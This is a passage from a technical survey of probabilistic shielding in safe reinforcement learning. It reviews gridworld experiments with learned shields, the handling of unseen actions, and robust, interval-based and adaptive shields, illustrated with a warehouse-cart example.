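Tappler, Pranger and colleagues tested this on 24 grids, using three layouts in eight sizes each, and repeated every experiment 30 times. In the first layout, a direct route led over slippery tiles next to pits. The shield made no difference on its three smallest grids. On the fourth smallest, shielded learners began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded ones took roughly twice as long. On the two largest, unshielded learners still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes.

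In the second layout, the shield made hardly any difference at any grid size, probably because the best routes were further from the pits. In the third, where walls and pits blocked the shortest route, the shield helped on the larger grids. On the largest grid, shielded learners reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded learners had not done so after 30,000.

The shield was most useful when the learned MDP had fewer states than the grid had tiles. On the small grids, the learned MDP had more states than the grid had tiles. Without the position, the same history of labels could lead to different places, and IOAlergia had to create extra states to represent this.

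These results show that learned shields can reduce accidents during training, but the learner must have some accidents before the shield can learn from them. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues state that they cannot enforce absolute safety.

The shield also limits risk relative to the best available action and only over the next two steps. If the best action at every step had no risk, a learner could still accept a 5% risk each time. After 20 such steps, its chance of avoiding every pit would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

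### Actions that the shield has never seen

Some actions never occur in some states of the learned MDP. During training, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues assume that such an action leaves the state unchanged, so that the shield doesn't prevent exploration. For the final shield, they assume that the action leads straight to a violation.

The second assumption can make the shield less safe, even though it sounds cautious. If the warehouse drivers had never slowed down near people, the final shield would treat "slow" as certain to cause a collision and block it, leaving "go" as the only action. A designer can avoid this by marking some actions, such as braking, as always available, if independent evidence shows they are safe.

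New traces may not correct such mistakes, because the shield affects which traces the learner collects. Suppose a learner tries "slow" three times near a person and has one collision. The estimated risk is 33%, compared with about 10% for "go", so the shield blocks "slow". The learner then collects no more data on "slow", and the estimate stays at 33% however long training continues. If the true risk is 2%, about 6% of learners will have at least one collision in their first three tries.

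The convergence theorem for IOAlergia doesn't help here either, because a shield by design stops some actions from recurring. More data does improve the estimates for the actions that the shield allows, provided the states are right. If a state groups situations with different risks, each new shield changes how often the learner meets each situation, and therefore the average risk estimated for that state in the next MDP.

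### Shields that allow for estimation error

Most work on shields assumes the model is known. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a strong assumption and suggests learning a cautious estimate of the model in stages. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), shields that rely on learned models can provide provable safety if the models' accuracy is formally guaranteed. Several methods from 2026 get such a guarantee from interval MDPs.

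*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* is the closest to passive learning, because it builds the shield from a fixed dataset. The analyst must know which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. The shield allows an action only if following it with the safest actions keeps the probability of a violation below a limit, even for the worst transition probabilities within the intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action it allows also meets this limit in the real system.

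The guarantee covers single actions and assumes that the best actions follow, so a policy made up entirely of allowed actions can exceed the limit. With the cart's true probabilities, choosing "go" once in "near" and always slowing down afterwards leads to harm with probability 10.4%. A shield with a limit of 11% would therefore allow "go" each time, but a driver who always goes has a harm probability of 12.2% from "near".

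The experiments combined the shield with methods for improving an old policy from its own traces. On four test problems, the shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones when data was scarce, and about equally well when it was plentiful. In a maze with two moving ghosts and 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size.

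But the paper uses the rewards to assess safety, and these are negative only for unsafe states. A policy with a negative average reward must sometimes reach an unsafe state. A positive average doesn't show that the probability of harm is below the limit, because rewards for reaching the goal can outweigh the penalties for some accidents.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that limits the probability of harm over the whole run. The shield keeps a budget, which is the probability of harm still allowed. At each step, the policy assigns a budget to each possible next state, and their average must not exceed the current budget, even in the worst case.

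With the cart's true probabilities and a limit of 1%, the budget in "clear" starts at 1%. One departure in five leads to "near", so the budget can be 5% there and zero in "done". Slowing down at the first encounter and all later ones uses about 2.5 of those 5 percentage points. The shield can let the driver choose "go" in up to 32% of first encounters, if the driver always slows down afterwards. At 32%, the total is 0.2 × 5% = 1%.

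Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows stays within the safety limit, with the same confidence as the intervals. They also prove that the shield doesn't exclude any policy that is safe in the worst case. In their experiments, shields based on point estimates sometimes failed to keep policies within the limit.

Their shield can exist only if some policy meets the limit in the worst case. For the warehouse log, the lowest worst-case harm probability of any policy is 4.4%, so no shield exists for a limit of 1%. This is the "undecided" case in the last row of the verdict table. A shield would exist for a limit of 5%, but it would allow the driver to always choose "go" and forbid always choosing "slow", because "slow" has so little data. Always going has a true harm probability of 2.44%, which is within the limit, but the shield would prevent the driver from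 following the safer policy of always slowing down.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, lets the learner collect new data and recomputes the shield as the intervals narrow. In its example, an action has a risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, so there may never be enough data to tell whether the risk is within the limit. An optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows the action, which produces that data but may expose the system to excessive risk. For physical systems, it is usually better to collect the data in a simulator or under supervision than in normal operation with an optimistic shield.

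Each new shield is also another chance for an interval to miss the true value. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), which builds shields from data for a class of systems with continuous states, leaves a more precise treatment of repeated updates to future work. A simple solution is to divide the failure probability among the updates in advance or to use confidence sequences. Both widen the intervals, so more actions remain undecided for longer.
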